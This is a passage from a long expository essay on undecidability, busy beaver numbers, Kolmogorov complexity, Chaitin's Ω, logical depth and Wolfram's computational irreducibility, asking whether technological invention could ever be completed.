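The Paris–Harrington theorem of 1977 follows the same pattern. Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Frank Ramsey proved a general theorem: any large enough crowd contains a subgroup of any chosen size in which a given relation holds everywhere or nowhere, whether the relation is among pairs, triples or larger sets of people. Paris and Leo Harrington numbered the people and required the subgroup to have at least as many members as its lowest number. The strengthened statement is true and can be proved in standard set theory, but not in Peano arithmetic. The required crowd size grows faster than every computable function that can be proved in Peano arithmetic to be defined for all inputs. For any particular choice of sizes, one could check the claim by brute force, given enough time.

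Both theorems can be proved using much less than the full strength of ZFC. The logician Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for equally concrete statements whose proofs need large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets too big for their existence to be proved in ZFC. He has produced many examples, though not all with published proofs. Feferman said in 2006 that logicians had found natural-looking arithmetical statements of this general kind, but that none had interested mathematicians beforehand. He also said that nobody had shown any existing open problem of arithmetic to be independent even of Peano arithmetic.

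One result in this area comes close to computing. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a large class of properties of networks can always be tested quickly, because a finite list of forbidden patterns settles whether a network has the property. With Friedman, they showed in 1987 that the theorem needs unusually strong axioms, although ZFC is more than enough. But their proof doesn't produce the lists. For example, nobody has a complete list for the property of being drawable in space with no knotted loop. We know that a fast test based on such a list exists, but nobody can run it, so a usable test has to be found by other means.

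### Busy beavers

Busy beaver numbers show that even statements about small Turing machines can be unprovable. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting when started on a blank tape, counting only machines that halt. Tibor Radó introduced the idea in 1962. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because it could then be used to decide whether any such machine halts. If a machine with n states is still running after BB(n) steps, it will never halt.

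In 2024 an online collaboration announced a proof that BB(5) is 47,176,870, which a computer had checked line by line. According to the Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, the work took two years and reduced the problem to about 180 million machines. The proof has to show that each machine either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*, Aaronson's post on the result, explains that there is no systematic method for finding why a machine never stops.

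With six states the numbers become hard to describe. The notation 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10), a tower of three tens, and 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens. In 2022 the lower bound for BB(6) was a tower of 15 tens, which has more digits than the universe has atoms, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). In June 2025 a contributor with the username mxdys raised the bound to more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1, the latest record in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. This expression starts with a tower of about eight tens. The value of that tower is the number of tens in a second tower, whose value is the number of tens in a third.

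The exact value of BB(6) is unknown. On 30 October 2026, the wiki listed 608 machines that nobody had formally settled, half as many as at the end of February. According to the wiki, AI systems were responsible for part of the recent progress. One of the remaining machines, called Antihydra, stops only if a simple arithmetical process with no obvious pattern reaches a certain condition. The machine almost certainly runs forever, but nobody knows how to prove it.

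If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(n) for large enough n. Aaronson, in a reply to a reader in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, calls the reason conceptually simple. Suppose a machine with n states lists all the theorems of ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. If there were a proof in ZFC that BB(n) equals some particular number, one could also prove in ZFC that the machine runs for more steps than that. That would prove that the machine runs forever, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency. The hard part is building such a machine with few states.

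The Turing machine in *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (Yedidia, 2015) has 340,943 states. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) reduced the number to 7,910. BusyBeaverWiki lists the main steps since then.

| States | Date | Credited to | Computer-checked proof listed |
|---|---|---|---|
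| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | no |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | no |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | no |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | no |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | no |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | no |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | "Mira", using ChatGPT | yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | yes |

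The record is therefore 215 states. Only the last three machines have proofs checked in Rocq, the proof-checking program formerly called Coq, and AI systems helped write all three. The claim about the 7,910-state machine is less well supported than the others because it relies on a result by Friedman for which nobody has published a proof.

So if ZFC is sound, it cannot determine BB(n) for any n of 215 or more. It can determine BB(5), and whether it can determine the values from BB(6) to BB(214) is open. In his 2020 survey Aaronson conjectured that ZFC already fails by n = 20. After the BB(6) records of June 2025, he wondered whether he should guess 7, 8 or 9 instead. Stronger axioms only move the boundary. In February 2026 BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reported a 493-state machine for which ZFC cannot settle whether it halts, even with one of the large cardinal axioms added.

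A 215-state machine has at most 430 rules, which would fit on a few sheets of paper, so unprovable behaviour doesn't need a complicated device. But anyone who built the machine would just see it running. Its behaviour over the first trillion steps, or the first 10^100, is decidable. ZFC leaves open only whether it would run forever, and no machine in a finite universe can do that.

### Learning from samples and the spectral gap

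Two results have brought independence closer to practical subjects, and it is worth asking of each what remains when sizes and precision are finite.

In *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), Shai Ben-David and colleagues asked when it is possible to learn from random samples, as machine learning programs do. In one example, every visitor to a website corresponds to a point between 0 and 1, each advertisement appeals to a finite set of points, and every such set has an advertisement. The task is to use a limited sample of visitors to pick an advertisement that appeals to nearly as large a share of all visitors as the best one would. If the continuum hypothesis is true, a method that always succeeds exists, but ZFC alone does not settle whether there is one.

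The problem does not arise on any real computer. If the computer stores each visitor as a 64-bit point, there are finitely many possible visitors, and some advertisement appeals to all of them. Infinitely many points are also manageable if they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. After 99 visitors, one can choose an advertisement that appeals to every point up to the highest number seen. This choice can fail for the next visitor only if that visitor's number is higher than all 99. The probability of that is at most 1/100, because the next visitor is no more likely than any of the others to have the highest number.

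The independence result requires a continuum of exactly located visitors and a very broad definition of a method. Ben-David and colleagues counted any mathematical function from samples to advertisements as a method, whether or not a program could compute it, and identified this breadth as the source of the difficulty. Whether a particular program learns a particular task with finite precision is a question about whole numbers, so the continuum hypothesis can't affect the answer.

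The second result is a better case for Dyson. The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. It strongly affects how the material behaves near absolute zero, and certain phase changes happen where the gap closes. In *Undecidability of the spectral gap* (2015), Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf considered an infinite flat grid of identical particles that interact only with their neighbours. They designed the interactions so that the lowest-energy state contains a record of a computation, with longer runs in larger regions. Whether the grid has a gap depends on whether the program stops.

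No algorithm can take a description of the interactions in an infinite material and always determine correctly whether the material has a spectral gap, a basic physical property. For some of these materials the question is independent of ZFC, even though the equations are simple and completely known. Undecidable statements therefore arise in the physics of infinite matter, not only in pure arithmetic as Feferman suggested.

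The energy levels of a finite sample, by contrast, are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and a computer can find them to any accuracy, since a finite grid has room for only a finite number of steps of the program. The matrix may be too large to handle in practice. For a 10 by 10 grid of particles with two states each, it has 2^100 rows, about 10^30, and the particles in the 2015 construction have vastly more than two states. But this is a practical limit, which more computing power or a better algorithm could ease.

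Limited precision is an even bigger problem for the construction. The binary digits of an interaction strength encode the program's input, so a tiny change in that strength changes the computation, and no laboratory can set it exactly. The construction still gives physicists a practical reason for caution, because they often calculate the behaviour of small samples and extrapolate to large ones. Cubitt and colleagues' materials can look the same at every size up to some threshold and then change abruptly, and no general method can find that threshold. Nobody has found a natural material that behaves like this.

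### New axioms and shorter proofs

Most statements that matter to engineers are decidable in principle, but that doesn't help when the proof is too long to write down. A circuit with 300 input wires has 2^300 possible inputs, about 2 × 10^90, so nobody will ever verify it by trying them all, and engineers need a short proof instead. The best argument for the practical value of new axioms is that they can provide such proofs.

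Gödel announced a theorem of this kind in 1936. A later, more general form, due to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, applies to any formal system F that contains basic arithmetic and any statement A with no proof in F. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of F has a proof of some length n when A is added as an axiom, but its shortest proof in F alone is longer than f(n). For example, f(n) could be a tower of n tens.

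The argument relies on the fact that no program can decide which statements are theorems of a consistent system containing arithmetic. Suppose there were a computable limit on how much the new axiom could shorten proofs. Take any statement C. With A as an axiom, "A or C" has a proof of a couple of lines. If "A or C" is also a theorem of F, its shortest proof there would have to be within the limit, so a program could check whether it is a theorem by trying every proof up to that length. But "A or C" is a theorem of F exactly when C follows from F together with "not A". The program would therefore decide which statements are theorems of F together with "not A". That system contains arithmetic, and it is consistent because A has no proof in F, so the computable limit cannot exist.

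One concrete example is the claim that no proof in ZFC with fewer than n symbols ends in a contradiction. If this is true, it can be proved in ZFC by checking every string of fewer than n symbols. With the added axiom that ZFC is consistent, the proof takes a few lines however large n is. Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that without the axiom, the proof's length must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, so for large enough n the proof would not fit in the universe. A reader commenting under Aaronson's post makes the same point about busy beavers. Some small machines stop after an unimaginably long run, and this is easy to prove if one assumes that ZFC is consistent, but the shortest proof in ZFC is about as long as the run.

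New axioms can reliably prove claims of the form "this never fails" even if the axioms are false, as long as they are consistent with basic arithmetic. If a device could fail, the failure would be a finite event that could be proved, and a consistent system can't also prove that it never happens. A large cardinal axiom could therefore certify a circuit even if the infinite sets it describes don't exist. Gödel's second theorem means the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so we have to assume it, but mathematicians have worked with some large cardinal axioms for most of a century without finding a contradiction.

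How often this would help is unknown. Feferman discusses Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved with concepts that go far beyond whole numbers. Nobody knows whether a purely arithmetical proof exists. Powerful concepts do seem to help people find proofs they would otherwise never find, but in all the cases that have mattered to science the concepts fit inside ZFC. Some statements provably have vastly shorter proofs under stronger axioms, but logicians built nearly all the known examples for the purpose. Nobody has yet found a fact about a circuit, program or material that has a usable proof from a large cardinal axiom but only an impossibly long one in ZFC.

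## Whether most mathematical truths are useless

Formal systems leave infinitely many truths unproved, but the examples that logicians study are carefully built. The technological value of endless mathematics depends more on what ordinary truths are like. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s, suggests that a sizeable share of truths are about particular strings of digits that have no pattern, and that nobody could do anything with these truths.

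### Most strings have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a million times. The choice of programming language matters little for long strings, since a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another.

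Most strings have no such shortcut. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Programs are also strings of bits, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−10) = 2^(n−9) − 1 programs of at most n − 10 bits. Each prints at most one string, so fewer than one n-bit string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) gives the general result that at most one n-bit string in 2^c has complexity below n − c.

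People call a string random if no program much shorter than the string prints it. Random strings are easy to produce. If we toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the chance that a program shorter than 999,000 bits prints the string is less than 1 in 10^300.

### Chaitin's theorem

It is almost never possible to prove that a particular long string is random. Suppose a formal system F contains arithmetic and has only true theorems. A program can go through the proofs in F one by one until it finds a proof that some string has complexity greater than 20,000, then print that string. If the instructions for checking proofs take 10,000 bits and writing down the number 20,000 takes another 15, the whole program has about 10,015 bits. If it found such a proof, this program of about 10,015 bits would print a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. The search therefore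 never succeeds, and F contains no such proof. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words" itself names that number in fewer than a billion words.

Chaitin proved in the early 1970s that every such system F has a constant c for which F contains no proof that any particular string has complexity greater than c. More than 99.8 percent of strings of 20,010 bits have complexity above 20,000, and so do nearly all longer strings. If c is at most 20,000, then for each such string x, the universal statement "no program of 20,000 bits or fewer prints x" is true but has no proof in F.

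Gödel's method produces, for any suitable formal system, a specific truth that the system cannot prove. But *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) proves that no program can take any such system and name a string whose complexity exceeds Chaitin's limit for it. A long enough string of coin tosses almost certainly exceeds that limit, so Bienvenu and colleagues asked whether mathematicians could get new axioms by tossing coins. Mathematicians would record a long series of tosses as a string x, add the axiom that x has high complexity, and accept a tiny risk that the axiom is false.

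This produces truths that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, but Bienvenu and colleagues showed that it doesn't help prove any statement chosen in advance. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that at most one in a thousand of the candidate axioms is false, and that more than one in a thousand would each give a proof of some statement A. Then at least one of the axioms that lead to A is true, so A is true. This reasoning is itself a proof of A in Peano arithmetic, so the coin isn't needed.

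A few statements of the same form are very useful. With specially chosen strings, one axiom about complexity for each length n is enough to prove every true universal statement, including the Riemann hypothesis if it is true. But adding an axiom for most of the strings of each length can still leave the system weak. Random axioms may also shorten proofs. If every proof that uses them could be replaced by an ordinary proof of comparable length, then NP and PSPACE, two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, would be the same.

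### Chaitin's number Ω

Chaitin also defined a number, Ω (omega), whose digits contain the answers to infinitely many questions. Ω is the probability that a computer eventually stops if coin tosses determine the bits of its program. The programming language must be one in which no program is the beginning of another, so that a computer reading one bit at a time can detect where a program ends. The computer reads any particular program of k bits with probability 1/2^k, so Ω is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that eventually stop.

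Suppose someone gave us the first n binary digits of Ω. We could run all programs in parallel and keep a total, adding 1/2^k whenever a program of k bits stops. The total climbs towards Ω, so it eventually reaches the number formed by those n digits. After that, less than 1/2^n remains to be added. A program of n bits or fewer would add at least 1/2^n by stopping, so any such program that is still running will never stop.

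The first n binary digits of Omega determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Twenty digits would be enough for all of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 bits. Chaitin pointed out in *The Halting Probability Omega* that a relatively small number of digits would in principle be enough to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is false.

But a formal system can determine only finitely many of these digits. Someone who knew the first n could list everything that programs of up to n bits print, then choose a string that isn't on the list. That string has complexity greater than n, so no program much shorter than n bits can print the digits. In the LISP dialect that Chaitin used in *The Limits of Mathematics*, a program for the first n digits needs more than n − 8,000 bits. If a formal system settled every digit, a program of fixed length could search its proofs and print as many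 digits as we liked, which is impossible. *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, by Calude and Jürgensen, gives a proof that also rules out settling infinitely many scattered digits.

The number of digits depends heavily on the programming language. Robert Solovay designed one for which ZFC cannot determine a single digit, according to *From Heisenberg to Goedel via Chaitin*. Raatikainen's *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability* (2000) describes languages for which a formal system can determine as many digits as one likes, though never all of them.

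Even someone who had the digits would struggle to use them, because no computable function of n limits how long the total takes to reach the first n digits. If one did, we could solve the halting problem without knowing Ω. The wait grows about as fast as the busy beaver numbers. A program of a few hundred bits can probably simulate the record-holding six-state machine, so anyone using a few hundred digits would have to wait at least as long as that machine runs.

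Knowing Ω would therefore give us nearly total knowledge but almost no usable power. Raatikainen notes why the knowledge would not be total. Peano arithmetic with every true universal statement added would determine every digit of Ω but still could not prove the Paris–Harrington theorem.

### Whether theorems can outweigh their axioms

Chaitin concluded more broadly that a set of axioms cannot yield theorems containing more information than the axioms do. If he were right, mathematicians would need axioms containing more and more information to keep making substantial discoveries.

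The logician Michiel van Lambalgen objected in 1989 that the complexity of axioms is a poor measure of their information, and Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, strengthened the case. Theorems of unlimited complexity follow from a few short axioms. For example, "n + 1 = 1 + n" can be proved in ordinary arithmetic for every n, including numbers with a million random digits. Conversely, a long list of equations of the form n = n, with random numbers for n, is a very complex set of axioms, even though every equation on the list follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself.

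Raatikainen also showed that the constant in Chaitin's theorem depends on how one numbers the programs. If a string's complexity is defined as the smallest number assigned to a program that prints it, some numbering makes the constant zero for both ZFC and the far weaker Robinson arithmetic.

Chaitin partly retreated in 1992, claiming only that nobody can both prove a theorem much more complex than the axioms and know that it is more complex. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) tried to vindicate more of the original idea, but Salehi (2023) points out in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* that Porter settled for a much weaker version.

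The two sides also disagree about what Ω means. In *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, Chaitin called its digits "true for no reason", because no principle simpler than the digits implies them. Raatikainen replied in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a post to a logicians' mailing list, that many beautifully simple theorems can be proved only from axioms more complex than the theorems themselves. By Chaitin's standard these would also be true for no reason, which Raatikainen thought preposterous.

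Raatikainen's objections are convincing, and they support the case for endless discovery. Short axioms have theorems of unlimited complexity, so a civilization would not run out of complicated theorems to prove even if it never adopted a new axiom.

### The share of truths that are provable

In 2005 Calude and Jürgensen published a more precise version of the idea that most truths are unprovable. They claimed that in any sound formal system containing arithmetic, the share of true sentences of length n that the system can prove tends to zero as n grows.

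They scored each sentence by its complexity minus its length. "n + 1 = 1 + n" has a low score however large n is, because the sentence gets longer as it gets more complex. They argued that every theorem scores below some fixed bound, while the share of all strings that score below any fixed bound tends to zero. The share of strings that are true sentences doesn't tend to zero, because for any fixed m, the sentence "x has complexity greater than m" is only a fixed number of symbols longer than x and is true whenever x is long enough.

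Grenet's *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009) corrected a mistake in the paper and restated the result. Salehi found a more serious flaw. For any sentence A, "if 0 = 1, then A" is a theorem, and its score differs from A's by at most a fixed amount. Sentences can have arbitrarily high scores, so theorems can too, and the bound the proof relies on does not exist.

The claim itself also fails in an ordinary notation. For every sentence A, true or false, "0 = 0 or A" is a theorem only a few symbols longer than A. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible sentences by at most roughly the size of the alphabet, so these trivial theorems alone make up at least some fixed share of all sentences, however long the sentences are.

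*Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) gives a short proof of a weaker claim, that the truths a given system cannot prove also make up at least a fixed share of all sentences. The proof uses sentences of the form "x is random", which are true for nearly all long strings x but provable for only finitely many.

So a sizeable share of both the provable and the unprovable truths are sentences nobody wants, and counting them by length reflects the notation more than the mathematics.

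### Logical depth

Complexity is a poor measure of worth, since the most complex strings are random. The physicist Charles Bennett advocated another measure, logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program does little more than print a stored copy of the string.

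Deep strings have short programs that take a long time to run. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives the example of a row of cells that a simple rule updates step by step. Recording one cell for N steps gives a string of N bits. The rule and the starting row are easy to describe, but computing the string takes about N^2 operations, as far as anyone knows.

Bennett's exact definition accounts for slightly longer programs that run much faster. A string has depth greater than d, with b bits of significance, if every program that prints it within d steps is at least b bits longer than the shortest program that prints it.

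Bennett proposed "depth as a formal measure of value" in a passage that *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes. A deep object saves its owner the work of computing it. The table that helped to solve checkers is probably an example, since the game's rules are short and the computation was enormous.

Depth also explains why Ω is so hard to use. The full list of answers to the halting problem is deep, and according to Doty and Moser's *Feasible Depth*, Bennett took this as evidence that the list is useful. Ω contains the same information but is random, and therefore shallow. Bennett's "slow growth law" says that no fast process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one, and for infinite sequences, "fast" covers any process with a computable time limit. So no method of extracting the answers from Ω can work within a computable time limit.

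Logical depth measures how much computation an object can save, whether or not anyone needs that computation. A record of a pointless simulation that ran for a year may be very deep, while a randomly chosen password is shallow but valuable to its owner. Depth is also uncomputable, so no program can pick out the deep strings. Deep strings are rare as well. A count in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) shows that nearly all strings of any given length are random and shallow.

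### Rare is not the same as finite

Even if useful truths become ever rarer among longer sentences, they need not run out. For example, there are 1,000 square numbers up to a million and a million up to a trillion, so their share falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The share keeps falling towards zero, but there are infinitely many squares.

The share also depends on the order in which we list things. If we write the whole numbers as 1, 2, 4, 3, 9, 5, 16, 6 and so on, alternating squares with other numbers, every number still appears exactly once, but half the numbers in the list are squares. Ordering sentences by length is a choice too, and mathematicians don't look for useful theorems by picking sentences at random.

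So the abundance of useless truths does not support the conjecture that technology can be completed. The abundance of truths doesn't support endless invention either, because we can't infer the number of capabilities from the number of truths. With the single skill of long multiplication, a person can work out infinitely many true equations. There are infinitely many true statements about an alarm with two on-off sensors, but only 16 possible rules for when it sounds. We can also have a capability without the matching theorem, as when we produce a random string by tossing a coin and cannot prove that it is random. Even an infinite supply of *useful* truths might bring only ever smaller gains on the same few goals.

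## Computational irreducibility and the argument for endless invention

Stephen Wolfram bases his case for endless invention on the behaviour of simple programs. He thinks most programs with complicated behaviour have no shortcut to their results, so there will always be something left to invent.

### Rule 30

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that all change together at every step. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns and a rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight new colours as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

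| Left, middle and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A single black cell grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001. The colours in the middle column begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continue with no known pattern. Finding the middle cell after t steps by running the rule takes t^2 cell updates, or a trillion for a million steps.

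Wolfram calls a process like this computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much work as running it. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), called the definition "somewhat loose", because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. A preprint, *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), gives a more exact definition, which requires that, for almost all starting states, any method of predicting the state after t steps take time at least proportional to t. This definition still allows large speedups. Finding rule 30's middle cell after a million steps takes about a trillion operations by direct simulation, and the process would still count as irreducible if another method needed only a million.

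### What is proved and what is conjecture

Wolfram explains irreducibility with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations. A brain or computer that tries to predict such a system is no more sophisticated than the system itself, so in general it cannot work out the result in fewer steps than the system takes.

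For a few systems, there are proofs that prediction has limits. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that rule 110, another of the 256 rules, can carry out any computation given the right starting row. No program can therefore answer every question about its long-run behaviour, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear, because these questions include the halting problem. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that rule 110 computes efficiently, so an enormous shortcut for predicting it would give an enormous shortcut for every other computation. The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result about how much time problems need, rules that out.

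Universal computation can come from very simple parts. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, assigned rules 36, 37 and 5 in turn to the cells along a row. Each rule alone settles into a frozen or repeating pattern, but together they reproduce rule 110 exactly, using three cells for each of its cells and three steps for each of its steps. In simulations on rows above a modest size, 91 to 100 percent of runs from random starting rows settled into this behaviour.

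Nobody has a comparable proof for rule 30. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe the irreducibility of most complicated-looking automata as a hypothesis that Wolfram based on numerical experiments. More recently, in the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, he trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour. It predicted the simple stretches well and usually failed on the complicated ones. That fits his view, but a different network or another method might have done better.

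The principle also has a logical gap, because two machines that can do the same computations may do them at very different speeds. A universal computer could pause between its steps for 1 tick of the clock, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. Its long-run behaviour would still be undecidable, but a million ticks would contain only about 20 real steps, so anyone could find its state after a million ticks by computing just those steps. The 2025 preprint claims to prove that undecidability implies irreducibility, and this computer is a counterexample.

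Undecidable problems also vary in difficulty. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently found problems that no program can solve but that are easier than the halting problem. Klaus Sutner later constructed cellular automata whose long-run behaviour has this intermediate difficulty. These examples are artificial, so they don't refute a claim about *almost all* systems, but they mean the claim can't be true by definition and needs evidence.

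### Infinitely many pockets of reducibility

Irreducibility limits what people can work out, so by itself it gives little reason for optimism about invention. Wolfram's argument depends on exceptions to it. In his 2023 essay, he claims that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict without running the whole process. Technology advances when people find such a pocket and use it to get a result without attending to the underlying details. Because there are infinitely many pockets, he concludes that inventions will never run out.

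Rule 30 shows that the mathematical part of this can be right. If the pattern starts from a single black cell and we number the cells in each row from its left edge, the first cell is always black, which is the kind of feature Wolfram gives as an example. From the third row on, the second cell is black, the third is white and the fourth alternates. The colour of cell k depends only on cells k − 2, k − 1 and k of the row before. If cells k − 2 and k − 1 follow repeating patterns, cell k must eventually repeat too, because it has only two possible colours. So every numbered position ends up repeating. We can predict the tenth cell after a trillion steps with a few minutes' work on paper, and there is a similar prediction for each of the infinitely many positions.

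But all these predictions come from one short argument, and someone who understands it learns nothing new from the millionth case. They also don't help predict the middle column, which moves one place further from the left edge at every step.

Wolfram takes up the objection, asking "What if nobody cares?" One of his replies is that nobody cared about the silicon in a rock until people made microprocessors out of it. This is a good reason not to dismiss a regularity because it looks useless today, but it doesn't show that infinitely many regularities will become useful.

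Wolfram's better reply is that irreducible processes in nature and society will keep producing surprises. People who care about anything, including their own survival, will have to deal with events that their existing automation doesn't cover. He gives the example of computer networks, which seemed to finish a job but then created the new one of keeping them secure. Such surprises would create new goals even for people with no taste for novelty. Still, new problems don't always require new basic capabilities. Vaccine makers, for example, respond to new influenza strains largely with existing methods. Wolfram also remarks that people have made their world predictable in large part by building and controlling their surroundings, and a civilization could keep doing that to reduce the number of surprises.

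He overreaches when he says that for any criterion of fitness there will always be a way to do better, such as a Turing machine that runs longer before halting. This is true only if the machines can keep getting larger, because halting machines of each size have a maximum running time, given by the busy beaver numbers.

Wolfram later became more cautious. *Can AI Solve Science?* repeats that there must be infinitely many pockets, but adds that it's not clear "how significant these might be in things we care about". He reissued the 2023 essay as an ebook with a copyright date of 2026.

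### The coarse-graining experiments

The best test of what these pockets contain is Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (*Physical Review Letters*, 2004). They pointed out that physicists rarely need to know what every atom is doing, and asked whether a complicated automaton becomes predictable when viewed in less detail.

Their method groups every N neighbouring cells into one large cell, whose colour depends on the cells inside. The large cells need their own rule. Grouping the cells and then running this rule for one step must produce exactly the same row as running the original automaton for N steps and then grouping the cells. The researchers ruled out the trivial solution in which every large cell always has the same colour.

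Rule 146 is a successful example. It looks random, but if we group its cells in threes and colour a large cell black only when all three cells inside are black, the large cells follow rule 128, taking one step for every three steps of rule 146. Under rule 128, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so a black stretch loses one cell at each end at every step. A solid black stretch of 300 ordinary cells makes 100 large cells, so it disappears after 50 large steps, or 150 ordinary ones. We can predict this without running rule 146, but the prediction leaves out all the smaller, random-looking detail.

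Israeli and Goldenfeld found groupings of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether a larger search would find groupings for these.

The result for rule 110 is less impressive. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. If we group the cells in fives and colour a large cell black only when it contains 01010, every large cell is white after the starting row. This is a correct prediction about a system that can carry out any computation, but it covers only the absence of one short pattern. The researchers called it trivial. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) later took the experiments to show that a predictive theory may depend only on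 finding the right level of description, and cited rule 110 as a case. Rule 146 would have been a better example, although nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

In 2006 Israeli and Goldenfeld gave numerical evidence, but no proof, that almost every automaton has such a grouping if the groups are large enough. They tested 10,000 randomly chosen rules for each combination of group size and number of colours. The share of rules with at least one pattern that can't reappear, as in rule 110, approached 100 percent as the groups grew. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all 256 rules with groups of up to seven cells and found 56 further reductions of one rule to another. Many of these were also trivial, and rule 30 still had none.

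These experiments support Wolfram's claim that regularities are common even in complicated systems, but they also suggest that regularities are easiest to find where they are least informative. One of the most useful groupings in the 2006 paper is for rule 184, a toy model of one-lane traffic that was never thought to be irreducible. Grouping its cells in pairs separates empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which is what a driver would want to know.

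So there is no proof that infinitely many regularities include infinitely many useful ones, and the examples we can inspect count somewhat against it. In rule 30, infinitely many regularities come from one idea. In rule 110, we learn almost nothing from the predictable features that the researchers found. A supporter of Wolfram could plausibly reply that people don't look for technology in cellular automata, and that biology and materials may contain richer regularities. But then the case for endless invention depends on what biology and materials contain, and irreducibility adds little to it.

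### How irreducibility limits power

If a process is irreducible, no discovery can greatly reduce the computation needed to find its outcome. Suppose rule 30 has no shortcut and we want to know the colour of its middle cell after 10^30 steps. A machine that updated the whole row every billionth of a second would take more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe. We could guess black or white and be right half the time, but no civilization could ever find out the cell's colour.

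Irreducibility limits how far we can reduce the number of steps needed to predict a process, but not how quickly we can perform each step. Faster hardware can therefore still help us predict slower processes. Weather forecasters, for example, simulate the atmosphere step by step and finish before the weather arrives. This stops working when the process is itself a computer about as fast as ours. On safety, Wolfram also concludes that nobody can guarantee how an irreducible system will behave.

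The search for inventions can be irreducible too. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram warned that finding a program with a particular behaviour may take an irreducibly large search, so people trying to produce a specific piece of technology "can potentially always get stuck". He recommended studying what simple programs do in general and then looking for uses, as chemists build a library of substances and pick the ones they need. This approach worked for him when a search through small Turing machines found one with two states and three colours that was later proved able to do any computation.

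If Wolfram is right about this, irreducibility is a problem for Bostrom's completion conjecture. A useful design that people could find only by testing 10^100 candidates would be out of reach for any civilization with limited time and energy, even if each one were easy to test. The same obstacle reduces the number of inventions a civilization can make, so it doesn't support the case for endless invention either.

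It is hard to tell in advance which searches are like this. With groups of seven cells there are about 3.4 × 10^38 ways to colour the large cells, and testing a thousand a second would take about 10^28 years. Song and Grochow completed the search on an ordinary laptop by assigning colours one at a time and dropping a whole family of colourings as soon as one assignment led to a contradiction. In one case, two versions of their program needed about 1.35 million and 241,000 comparisons, but a starting point they found by luck needed only 60. They don't know whether some amount of brute force is unavoidable in the general problem.

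## How much better algorithms can still deliver

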